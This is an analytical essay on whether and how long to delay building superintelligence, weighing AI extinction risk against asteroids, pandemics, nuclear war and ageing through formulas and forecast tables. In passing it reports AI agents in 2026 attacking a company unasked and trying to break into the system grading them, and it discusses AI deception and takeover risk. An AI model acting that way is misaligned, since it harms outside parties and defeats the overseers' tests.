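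Matthew Barnett, also commenting on the essay, disputes that developers are caught in a race that none of them wants. An AI that killed everybody would kill its developers too, so they already have a strong reason to be careful. He thinks they hurry because they judge the risks and benefits differently. This explains part of their behaviour, but someone who considers only their own death may accept a risk that would be far too high for anyone who also considered the deaths of the other eight billion people.

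These objections concern whether the world would build only tools. They give no reason to think that tools would fail to stop a pandemic or find an asteroid. If companies and governments build a superintelligence anyway, they may want to use it for protection, but they can't justify building it by saying nothing else would have worked.

### Hazard by hazard

In the table below, "lesser AI" means narrow AI or any general system weaker than a superintelligence. The judgements apply to the next few decades, and those about inventions that don't exist yet are guesses.

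| Hazard | What is missing | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Telescopes to find the rest, and an interceptor ready to launch | People, with lesser AI to help search the images |
| Long-period comets | Earlier warning and a large interceptor on standby | People, at great expense; a superintelligence might build one faster |
| Supereruptions: famine | Stored food, and crops or factories that can replace lost harvests | People, with lesser AI to help plan |
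| Supereruptions: prevention | Any practical way to stop an eruption | Only a superintelligence, if there is a way |
| Natural pandemics | Faster detection, and vaccine factories and trial sites kept ready | People and lesser AI |
| Engineered pandemics, familiar kinds of pathogen | DNA screening, respirators, clean air and quick vaccines | People and lesser AI |
| Engineered pandemics that resist vaccines or spread silently | Treatments nobody knows how to make, and reliable detection of silent infections | Perhaps lesser AI; otherwise only a superintelligence |
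| Mirror life | An enforced agreement not to create it, and treatments in case somebody does | People for the agreement; lesser AI or a superintelligence for the treatments |
| Nuclear war | Trust, better verification and governments willing to disarm | People, with help from either kind of AI; only a superintelligence might disarm states by force |
| Nearby exploding stars | A shield for the Earth, or settlements far away | Only a superintelligence, if anyone |
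| Vacuum decay | Any warning or defence | Probably nobody |
| Weapons not yet invented | Early recognition of the danger and a defence in time | Unknown; a superintelligence could help most, but might also speed up their invention |

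## Working out the balance with numbers

### What a year's delay buys

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), Stephen McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built that year would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He thought Ord's 10% was too low for this purpose because Ord allowed for the safety work people will do over the century, and they had done little of it by 2022. McAleese also guessed that alignment research would take about fifty years to bring the risk close to zero, a fall of about one percentage point a year.

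He compared this with Ord's figures for other dangers. All natural risks together come to 1 in 10,000 a century, so a year's delay adds about 0.0001 percentage points, ten thousand times less than it removes. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage raise the yearly figure to about 0.003 points, still some 300 times less. If these were the only other dangers, McAleese writes, people could put off superintelligence for a thousand years without accumulating much risk. (By his figures it would be about 3%.)

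He is less sure about future technologies such as synthetic biology and nanotechnology, which he treats as step risks. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and his two catch-all categories combine to about 8% for the century, close to his 10% for AI.

But whether to wait another year depends on the risk per year rather than the totals. Spread evenly over a century, 8% is about 0.09 percentage points a year, less than a tenth of the risk McAleese thinks a year of alignment research removes. The even spread may be wrong, since the danger from an invention could be concentrated in a few years. If the whole 8% fell within a single decade, the risk would be nearly 0.9 points a year, and waiting through that decade would barely reduce the total risk.

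The weakest part of the comparison is its assumption that the risk falls at a constant rate. Cutting the risk from 50% to 49% is probably much easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%, because researchers solve the easy problems first. McAleese expected two other trends to cancel this out. More people would join the field, and their work would become more relevant as the AI they studied came to resemble a superintelligence. He added, correctly, that progress has an average rate whatever its shape, but the average doesn't help with a decision about next year, which depends on next year's progress.

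Suppose instead that the risk falls by the same proportion each year, from 50% to 0.1% over the same fifty years. The first year of work then removes almost six percentage points, and the last removes about 0.01. The other dangers add 0.09 points a year. If the risk falls in a straight line, every year of work removes more than that, so people should wait the full fifty years. If it falls by the same proportion each year, they should stop waiting after about 34 years, because further work would remove less risk than the other dangers add.

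### Recent estimates of AI risk

McAleese's inputs were guesses made before ChatGPT existed, and later estimates have not converged. When Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over the future, or 10% when the question was worded differently. In December 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, put the chance of extinction within thirty years at 10% to 20%. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which might include outcomes short of extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is almost certain if anybody builds a superintelligence with present methods, while the Persuasion Tournament's superforecasters put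 the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38%.

Most of these estimates allow for future safety work and for the possibility that nobody builds a superintelligence, so someone who estimates 10% for the century should probably start from a higher value. The calculations below still start from 10%, because it is near the middle of the published range and a lower starting risk favours an earlier launch.

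### Three removable hazards

Under Binder's formula, people should launch a superintelligence once the AI risk has fallen to *r* = *d*/(*k* + *d*), where *d* is the removable hazard and *k* is the yearly rate at which safety work reduces the AI risk. If the risk starts at *r*₀, the best wait is

*t* = ln(*r*₀/*r*)/*k*.

Ord's estimates give three values of *d*. The smallest covers only natural dangers, the next covers engineered pandemics, at 1 in 30 a century, and the largest covers every human-made danger except AI. Using these values assumes that the whole hazard can be removed, which favors the case for an early launch. The table uses *k* = 10%.

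| Removable hazard | Yearly chance | Acceptable AI risk | Best wait from 10% | Chance of success after the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 92 years | 99.99% |
| Engineered pandemics | 0.034% | 0.34% | 34 years | 98.5% |
| All human-made dangers except AI | 0.091% | 0.90% | 24 years | 96.9% |

In every row, an immediate launch has a 90% chance of success. At those odds, asteroids, volcanoes and natural diseases give almost no reason to hurry, and there is still a case for waiting about a generation even when the full list of human-made dangers is counted.

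The starting risk affects the best wait less than one might expect. With the largest hazard, the best wait is 17 years if the risk starts at 5%, 33 years if it starts at 25% and 40 years if it starts at 50%. But at a starting risk of 1%, one should launch after about a year, because the risk is already close to the acceptable level.

It is also possible to work out how slow safety progress would have to be for an immediate launch to be best. Setting the acceptable risk equal to the starting risk and solving for *k* gives

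*k* = *d*(1 − *r*₀)/*r*₀.

If the AI risk starts at 10%, waiting breaks even when that risk falls each year by a proportion equal to nine times the annual hazard. For all human-made dangers, that is 0.82% a year, which would halve the AI risk in about 85 years. For engineered pandemics alone it is 0.31%, and for natural dangers 0.0009%. Anyone who accepts Ord's figures and still wants to launch a superintelligence immediately, purely to prevent other catastrophes, has to believe that safety research is achieving almost nothing.

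The break-even is much higher for someone who thinks AI is already fairly safe. If the starting risk is 1%, the break-even is 99 times the hazard, or 9% a year for all human-made dangers. Someone with that view can reasonably favour launching soon even if safety research is going quite well.

### The superforecasters' figures

The next table repeats the calculation for the superforecasters in the Persuasion Tournament. It spreads their extinction forecasts evenly over the 78 years to 2100, starts from their 0.38% forecast for AI and again uses *k* = 10%.

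| Removable hazard | Yearly chance | Acceptable AI risk | Best wait | Break-even *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature | 0.00008% | 0.0008% | 62 years | 0.02% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.00013% | 0.0013% | 57 years | 0.03% |
| Engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons | 0.0011% | 0.011% | 36 years | 0.28% |
| Every cause except AI | 0.008% | 0.08% | 16 years | 2.1% |

The last row is the forecasters' probability for any cause minus their probability for AI. Most of that difference comes from dangers nobody named, or from inconsistent answers.

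Like Ord's figures, these support waiting for a decade or more, but the gain from waiting is much smaller. In the last row, waiting 16 years raises the chance of success from 99.6% to 99.8%. For people who think the gain is that small, other benefits and harms of superintelligence could easily outweigh it.

The tournament's specialists gave median estimates of 1% for engineered pathogens and 3% for AI. With those estimates, the acceptable risk is 0.13% and the wait is about 31 years. Launching now is not the better choice under either group's estimates.

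### How fast safety improves

All of these waits are based on *k* = 10%, a round number from Binder's example. Nobody can measure *k* directly, because nobody has built a superintelligence. The next table shows the results for other rates, with a starting AI risk of 10% and Ord's hazards.

| Yearly fall in AI risk (*k*) | Best wait, engineered pandemics | Best wait, all human-made dangers |
|---|---|---|
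| 1% | About 110 years | 18 years |
| 3% | 73 years | 41 years |
| 10% | 34 years | 24 years |
| 35% | 13 years | 10 years |

The last column rises and then falls, with the longest waits at moderate rates of safety improvement. A long wait achieves little if safety hardly improves, and if it improves quickly, people soon reach an acceptable risk.

The people closest to the technology disagree about which row applies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong. If that means halving the risk, *k* is about 35% if the halving takes two years and 69% if it takes one. Amodei thinks the same delay would have achieved little in 2023, when models could not act coherently or deceive anyone effectively. In his view, studying those models to prevent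 a later disaster would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria, but today's models provide rich evidence about what goes wrong.

This agrees with McAleese's expectation that safety research becomes more relevant as AI advances. It also suggests that a year of delay is worth more shortly before superintelligence than earlier. But even at 35% the formula gives a wait of ten years, far more than the one or two Amodei mentions. A rate that high is also unlikely to last, because the first problems researchers solve are perhaps the easiest.

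The AI Futures Project, a non-profit group that forecasts AI development, is less optimistic. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) says that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. The group doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even if AI does much of the safety research. This view fits a *k* of perhaps 10% to 20% better than one of 35%, although Lifland gives no rate. With a *k* of 15%, cutting the risk from 10% to 1% takes 15 years.

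The incidents of 2026 are some evidence for the lower rates. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked a company without being asked to and tried to break into the system that graded them. Amodei acknowledges similar but milder incidents at Anthropic, and worries that a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could cause catastrophic damage. After years of safety work, developers still could not reliably keep their systems to the task. However, the incidents are better evidence of how safe the systems were than of how quickly safety is improving. Developers also learn from such failures, which could help safety research.

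Delay can raise the AI risk as well as lower it. McAleese's main example is a hardware overhang, in which computer chips become so cheap and plentiful during the wait that many organisations can afford to build a superintelligence. More competitors would make agreement harder, and the smaller ones might have no safety staff. War or worsening relations between states could have the same effect. But he suggests that genetic enhancement might eventually produce people better able to solve alignment, though they would probably speed up AI too. *k* is the net result of these effects, so it could be low or even negative during a badly managed delay.

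At present, if people use the time for safety research, *k* seems very unlikely to be below 0.82% a year, because a decade of work on increasingly informative systems would then remove less than a tenth of the risk. It is much harder to say whether *k* is 5% or 50%.

### If AI progress makes pandemics likelier

The calculation so far keeps the removable hazard constant, but AI may raise it by helping people make pathogens. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey thought that one such advance would multiply the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic by five. If the extinction risk also rose fivefold from Ord's figure, to 0.17% a year, the acceptable AI risk would rise from 0.34% to 1.7%, and the best wait would fall from 34 years to 18. This probably overstates the change, since Ord's estimate already allows for some technical progress.

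A steady increase gives a similar answer. Suppose that the hazard starts at *d*₀ and grows at a rate *g* while the AI risk falls at a rate *k*. When the AI risk is small, people should launch once *kr* = *d*, which happens when

*kr*₀*e*^(−*kt*) = *d*₀*e*^(*gt*).

Taking logarithms gives

*t* = ln(*kr*₀/*d*₀)/(*k* + *g*).

With Ord's figure for engineered pandemics and *k* = 10%, if the hazard grows at 10% a year, doubling about every seven years, the wait falls from 34 years to 17. Rapid growth in the hazard is therefore a reason to launch earlier, though not immediately.

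How much a pause would slow this growth depends on what people pause. If every country stopped developing stronger AI, new models would no longer add to attackers' abilities. But models already released would remain available, people would find better ways to use them, and laboratory equipment would keep getting cheaper. The hazard would therefore keep growing, but more slowly.

A pause by one company would hardly affect it, because an attacker who couldn't get help from that company's next model could soon get help from a competitor's. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

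A third possibility is to hold back only superintelligence while weaker AI keeps improving. This would give people better tools for vaccines and detection, but attackers' tools would also keep improving at full speed. The longer waits in the first table therefore suit a broad, well-enforced pause better than a ban on superintelligence alone. Under a narrow pause, keeping *g* down would depend more on DNA screening and safeguards on models.

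### Whether growth shortens the danger

Some economists argue that slowing down is dangerous in itself, because it keeps humanity in a risky period for longer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with a world in which the yearly hazard depends only on the level of technology. Let *A* be that level, δ(*A*) the hazard at that level and *Ȧ* the speed of technological progress. The total risk that humanity accumulates is

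∫ δ(*A*) d*t* = ∫ δ(*A*)/*Ȧ* d*A*.

The right-hand side adds up the risk over levels of technology instead of years. Moving through a level twice as fast halves the risk at that level. If technology eventually makes the world safe, faster progress reduces the total risk, even when it raises the hazard for a while. If technology never makes it safe, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Permanent stagnation is the worst choice in this model because the hazard never goes away.

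A second reason for growth is that as people get richer, they should be willing to spend a larger share of their income on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. The hazard may then rise and later fall, as pollution has in some countries, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In one of the paper's numerical examples, where the hazard is 0.1% a year and technology grows by 2% a year, suddenly skipping ten years of development raises the chance of long-term survival from about 65% to 65.7%.

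That benefit is small compared with the possible harm from losing ten years of safety work. At *k* = 10%, ten years of this work reduce an AI risk of 10% by 6.3 percentage points. Ordinary economic growth might let people do the work sooner, but building a superintelligence sooner would not.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result covers state risks and an acceleration of every technology together, but they also give an example in which safety measures improve as time passes and don't speed up when dangerous technology does. The hazard at time *t* is *A*/(1 + *t*)², with *A* growing as (1 + *t*)^*n*. If *n* is 0.5, total risk is finite and some chance of survival remains. If *n* is 1.5, total risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Alignment research may well resemble this example if it needs years of human thought and testing while AI systems improve in months.

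For step risks, they find that the effect of speed depends on whether doing dangerous experiments together is worse than doing them one after another. Faster progress doesn't change the total risk if each experiment carries a fixed risk, but it can raise the total if hurrying makes each experiment riskier. They also assume that the government spends sensibly on safety. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of an earlier version, objects that countries fund dangerous technology out of fear of being conquered, however rich they are. Another reader, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, suspects that the argument fails if the risk from AI peaks high enough.

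In the 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. The business newsletter 2PM, in *Strategy* (2026), takes this to refute calls for a technological pause. But according to one of the passages it quotes, faster growth raises transition risk if the danger increases more than proportionally with the rate of experiments. Growth can also stay positive if one technology is delayed for twenty years while medicine, energy and everything else advance. The paper is a good argument against stopping progress forever, but hardly anyone who wants to delay superintelligence proposes that.

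### Governments and companies in danger

The government in Binder's example, which sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction, would wait only one year if the AI risk started at 10%. Under Ord's estimates of the hazards, humanity would do better to wait 24 years, and waiting only one would lower the chance of success from 96.9% to about 91%.

Competition makes this worse, because a government that expects a rival to launch soon sees a higher *d* and less benefit in waiting. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies say that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for slowing automated AI research. If these tools worked, each government would have less reason to fear that its caution would let a rival win.

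A treaty that only required governments to follow the formula would fail, because each government would calculate using the danger it faced. The treaty would have to reduce that danger, for instance by letting inspectors check that nobody else was secretly preparing to launch.

### The delays of 2026

Most of the delays that AI companies discussed in late 2026 were far shorter than those in the tables. In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a significantly stronger model can help develop the next one, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version.

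Delaying one step delays superintelligence by a shorter time. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate. Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that waiting 60 days before each new AI model would delay superintelligence by 126 days in total, and waiting 14 days would delay it by 37. During each wait, researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker.

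Some people outside the companies want a far longer delay. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July proposal from the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until 2040. The last row of the table shows this delay, assuming for illustration that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2028. The third column uses Ord's 0.091% a year for human-made dangers, and the last column uses an AI risk that starts at 10% and falls by 10% a year.

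| Measure | Delay to dangerous AI or superintelligence | Other risk added, percentage points | AI risk removed, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting one training run six weeks late | 3 days | 0.0007 | 0.008 |
| 14-day waiting period | 37 days | 0.009 | 0.10 |
| 60-day waiting period | 126 days | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| Waiting from 2028 to 2040 | 12 years | 1.1 | 7.0 |

In the first three rows, the delay removes about eleven times as much risk as it adds, and in the last row, more than six times as much. The added exposure to asteroids and pandemics is therefore a very poor objection to a delay of weeks or months. Even if the human-made hazard were five times Ord's figure, 126 more days of exposure to it would add less than 0.2 percentage points of risk.

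The more serious objection to the short delays is that they achieve little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei's proposals to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 85 km/h instead of 90, when the driver ought to stop. Under the table's assumptions, a 14-day waiting period would reduce AI risk from 10% to 9.9%. As Lifland suggests, it may still be worth having as practice for longer ones.

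Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland replies that the American lead over China is much shorter than the years needed to make AI safe, so the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, his group would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. This dispute is mainly about China and the pace of alignment research, and the risk of other catastrophes hardly affects it. By Ord's figures, a twelve-year delay would be worth the added exposure to those catastrophes if it cut the AI risk from 10% to anything below 9%.

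## How the answer depends on whose lives count

The waiting times calculated from Ord's and the superforecasters' figures do not account for everyone who would die of old age or illness during the wait, and counting those deaths can reverse the answer.

### Two ways of counting

On the person-affecting view, the only interests that count are those of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose, while the impersonal view also includes the lives of all possible future people.

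With Ord's figures for human-made dangers, waiting 24 years to launch a superintelligence raised the chance of success from 90% to 96.9%. About 170,000 people die every day, so roughly 1.5 billion would die during the wait. Suppose an aligned superintelligence would end ageing and disease as soon as it arrived. Launching immediately would then save, on average, 90% of the 8 billion people alive today, or 7.2 billion. Launching after 24 years would save 96.9% of the remaining 6.5 billion, or 6.3 billion. The person-affecting view therefore favours launching now, while the impersonal view favours waiting, because improving the chance of success by 6.9 percentage points for everyone who might ever live outweighs even 1.5 billion deaths.

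### The surgery analogy

Bostrom's 2026 paper takes the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal one for later work. He objects to critics who compare building a superintelligence to Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, while people who do without superintelligence still die within a few decades. He compares them to a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient has a small risk of dying each day, and the risk accumulates. The operation could kill the patient at once, but success would bring many healthy years. The patient might also wait for a better surgeon, at the risk of dying first.

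His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. The average person alive today can expect about 40 more years. Bostrom assumes that superintelligent medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the rate for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. That implies a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

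(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when *x* is below about 97%. If the superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

In reply to a forum commenter, Bostrom wrote that it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable, because the model shows only that average life expectancy goes up. The model leaves out the option of launching later, and it ranks a 3% chance of 1,400 years of life above a certain 40. Few people would agree with that ranking, and Bostrom himself notes that most would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once.

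The average also doesn't show who benefits. If only a tenth of humanity received the treatments, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the break-even risk would still be 77%, even though the other nine tenths would take that risk and gain nothing.

### Choosing a date

Bostrom's next model lets people wait while safety work reduces the risk. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch and *m*₁ the rate after it. If the AI risk starts at *r*₀ and falls at a rate *k*, the expected years of life from a launch in year *t* are

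(1 − *e*^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + *e*^(−*m*₀*t*)(1 − *r*₀*e*^(−*kt*))/*m*₁.

The first part is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, times the chance that it goes well, times the life expectancy afterwards. Setting the derivative to zero gives *m*₁ − *m*₀(1 − *r*) + *kr* = 0, where *r* is the AI risk at launch, and so

*r* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *k*).

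This formula is nearly the same as Binder's, but it uses the individual's death rate instead of humanity's yearly hazard. If safety work cuts the AI risk by 10% a year, the acceptable risk is about 19%. Binder's formula gave 0.9% for all human-made dangers except AI.

The table shows the best wait in several versions of the model, all with the risk falling by 10% a year. Each row after the first includes the changes in the rows above it.

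| Version of the model | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years count for less, by 3% a year | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life is twice as good after the launch | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| People are averse to risk | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Longer waits appear when the risk is very high and falls slowly. With a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, the first version gives 31 years. (The paper's table says 14.3, but a forum reader noticed the error, and the paper's own formula confirms the correction.)

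Even in the cautious last version, people accept a lot of danger. If the risk starts at 50%, they launch when it has fallen to 20.6%. This version also assumes fairly mild risk aversion. Bostrom bases it on studies of how people value years of life, and it implies that someone would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death to double the value of their remaining life. He thinks few people would take a similar bet at 50%, so people may be more cautious than the model assumes.

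### Ageing and disease drive the result

Most of the difference from the earlier calculations comes from the death rate before the launch, which is 2.5% a year. That is about 27 times the 0.091% yearly hazard that Ord's estimates imply for human-made catastrophes other than AI. Adding that hazard to the death rate raises the acceptable AI risk only from 18.6% to 19.2%. If the AI risk starts at 50%, the best wait falls from 9.4 years to 9.1. Asteroid risk, which Ord puts at 1 in a million per century, would change the best wait by less than a day.

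Disasters short of extinction matter more on this view, because the dead gain nothing from humanity's recovery. In reply to a commenter, Bostrom gave a big nuclear war and a bad engineered pandemic as examples. Such disasters still add little to the average person's risk of death. The Persuasion Tournament's experts gave nuclear weapons and pathogens a combined chance of about 12% of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100. Even if each such catastrophe killed half of humanity, the average person's yearly risk of dying in one would be about 0.08%.

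The acceptable risk depends only weakly on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years, which Bostrom admits he chose somewhat arbitrarily. It would be 15% with a life expectancy of 200 years and 19% with one of a million.

About 170,000 people die each day, or 0.8% of humanity a year, which is less than a third of the 2.5% that Bostrom's model assumes. His rate gives the right average lifespan, but it spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. Using the actual rate lowers the acceptable AI risk from 19% to about 6%. The acceptable risk would rise again as today's population aged, but the model overstates how many people would die during a short delay.

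The best date also differs from person to person. By the same formula, an 80-year-old with a 6% chance of dying this year should accept an AI risk of about 36%. A healthy 20-year-old, whose death rate is already as low as the one Bostrom hopes for, should accept almost no AI risk and wait. Bostrom agrees that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to hurry, and argues that giving priority to the worst off strengthens the case for speed. He expects people's concern for their relatives to roughly cancel out, since grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake while the young may want to hurry for their grandparents'.

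### Fast development, then a short pause

Bostrom sums up his practical conclusion as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they have a system they could deploy, then pause before deploying it widely. He expects safety research to speed up once that system exists, because researchers can study it directly and use it in their work.

In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at 70% a year for about four months, at 25% a year for the next year, and at 5% or less after that. If the risk starts at 20% or 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, which cuts the risk roughly in half. If it starts at 80%, the best pause is 6.3 years. If such a system would otherwise arrive in five years and the risk starts at 50%, the best plan is to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years.

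These rates are guesses, and the recommendation depends on them. The model also includes danger only from launch onwards, but OpenAI's agents carried out their July 2026 attack during a test, so a dangerous AI might cause harm before the pause ends.

The period just before superintelligence could also be more dangerous in other ways. Bostrom points out that AI slightly weaker than superintelligence might help people make new bioweapons, run swarms of armed drones or start a major war. It might also improve medicine, but new treatments need years of trials, so he thinks a sudden change in death rates is more likely to be an increase. If the death rate doubled during the pause, the best pause length for a starting risk of 20% would fall from 1.3 years to 6.6 months.

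Doubling it, however, would take an extra 2.5% a year, which is equivalent to a one-in-four yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Engineered pandemics could therefore matter in this way on the person-affecting view, but only if they become far more likely than the forecasts suggest.

Bostrom also lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. For example, work might move into secret or military projects, or a temporary ban might become permanent. Longer exposure to dangers from existing AI and from non-AI sources is only one of the fourteen. He finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive, since it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He adds that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

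### The impersonal calculation

In a 2003 paper, Bostrom took the impersonal view and estimated how many possible lives would be lost by delaying space settlement. The local supercluster of galaxies has about 10¹³ stars, so if ten billion people could live around an average star, it could support 10²³ people at a time. Delaying its settlement by a century would therefore lose about 10²³ possible lives, or more than ten trillion every second.

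He concluded that reducing the risk of existential catastrophe matters more than speed, despite this seemingly overwhelming argument for speed. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of it. Cutting that risk by one percentage point gains about as much, and more if the future is longer. Since galaxies last for billions of years, a one-point cut is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

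On this scale, waiting 24 years for safety work loses 24 billionths of the future, which is small enough to ignore in Binder's model. The remaining risk of waiting is that some other catastrophe ends humanity first. Asteroids and engineered pandemics therefore matter most on the view that favours patience, while the case for hurrying on the other view rests almost entirely on ageing and disease.

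The 2026 paper is partly consistent with Bostrom's earlier work. He wrote in 2003 that someone with a person-affecting view would have to balance safety against the chance of saving people alive today. *Superintelligence 27* notes that his 2014 book also says this view favours speed.

Many people probably hold something between the two views. A forum reader reran the 2026 model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting AI risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait before launch rises from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the AI risk at launch drops from about 19% to 6%. The sacrifice would be very unequal, because in the model nearly a quarter of the people alive today die during those 11 years, while the survivors have a better chance than they would with the 8-month wait.

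### Whether the view is worth modelling

In a discussion of Bostrom's paper on the forum LessWrong, Oliver Habryka compares this version of the person-affecting view to the outlook of someone willing to kill everybody standing in the way of their immortality. He argues that earlier generations who followed it would have gambled humanity's future on tiny chances of immortality. He also points out that people alive today care about the future. For example, governments plan nuclear waste storage centuries ahead, and almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if nobody alive suffered.

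Bostrom replied that he considers the view only one part of a more plausible mixture of moral views, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. He thinks governments act more as if they cared only about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live.

Both have a point. Governments spend far more on the living, but that doesn't show that voters would accept a 20% chance of human extinction in exchange for longer lives. Habryka is right that the paper sometimes drops its qualifications, as when it calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds under one moral view. The PDF calls it clear that people would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon, while the forum version calls it plausible, which seems closer to what the models can support.

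### Now or never

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that delaying superintelligence does not sacrifice the sick, because a rushed superintelligence that killed everyone would kill them too. They think sick people have better odds without it, through medical research helped by narrow AI and through brain preservation, the storage of people's brains after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them.

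If preserved brains could be revived, Bostrom's argument would be considerably weaker, because death during the wait would no longer be final. If half of those who died could later return, the acceptable AI risk in his model would fall from 19% to 10%. Nobody has ever revived a preserved brain. Bostrom thinks there is a somewhat decent chance that current preservation methods are good enough, but almost nobody uses them, and he considers the social obstacles formidable.

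Treatments for ageing would have a similar effect and might be easier to accept. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that they could cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. About as many people would then die during a fifty-year wait as die in ten years now, because five years would pass at the full death rate and 45 at a tenth of it. Several commenters complained that he never estimates how likely this is. The omission matters because that likelihood could change his answer more than most of the factors he models in detail.

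The disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is still mainly about how dangerous AI is. They expect near-certain extinction, and argue that a rushed launch would kill the same patients it is meant to save. If the chance of extinction is 10% instead, the launch would probably save those patients, and their argument is much weaker.

### If machines outlived humanity

Matthew Barnett doubts that the usual case for delaying superintelligence is utilitarian. An asteroid that killed everyone could end civilisation for good, whereas an AI that did so might go on to build its own civilisation, perhaps full of conscious beings with good lives. A utilitarian who counts all welfare equally should then regard the AI disaster as less bad. Barnett suspects that supporters of delay really want to preserve the human species. He argues that people alive today have good reason to hurry if the risk is fairly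 low.

One reply is that nobody has shown that an AI civilisation would be worth as much as a human one, to which Barnett answers that nobody has shown the opposite either. But deciding whether to delay takes only a rough idea of how much the answer could change the decision, not a proof.

Suppose a future run by unaligned AI is worth a fraction *v* of a good human future. The loss from an AI disaster is then multiplied by 1 − *v*, and the acceptable AI risk in Binder's formula becomes *d*/((*k* + *d*)(1 − *v*)). With Ord's figures for human-made hazards and *k* = 10%, raising *v* from 0 to 0.5 raises the acceptable risk from 0.9% to 1.8%. If the AI risk starts at 10%, the best wait falls from 24 years to 17, and people should launch at once only if *v* is above about 0.91. If the AI future were as bad as a human one would be good (*v* = −1), the wait would be 31 years. Barnett's argument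 therefore weakens the impersonal case for delay, but overturns it only for someone confident that a future run by unaligned AI would be nearly as good as ours.

### Wealth and longer life

In a 2024 model, the economist Charles Jones asks how long a society should use an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more. Society can tolerate a much higher total risk if the AI also reduces death rates.

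Suppose, using invented numbers, that a year of life is worth 6 units to someone today, and that becoming fifty times richer would add 3.9 units. To get that wealth, that person should accept a one-off risk of death of up to about 40% (1 − 6/9.9). If extra consumption loses its value faster, so that even unlimited wealth adds only 1 unit, the limit drops to about 14% (1 − 6/7). In both cases, doubling the length of life at today's income doubles the value of that life, which justifies a risk of up to 50%. Someone who is already comfortable therefore has a fairly weak reason to gamble for wealth alone, but can have a strong reason to gamble for a longer life.

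### Consent

A heart patient can refuse surgery without affecting anyone else's treatment, but launching a superintelligence would expose everyone to the risk, including people who would have refused. Jan Kulveit, another commenter on Bostrom's paper, objects that the analysis leaves out people's wishes and lets a utilitarian planner decide when to launch. People may want their children to live happily, or the world to continue, more than they want another thousand years of life.

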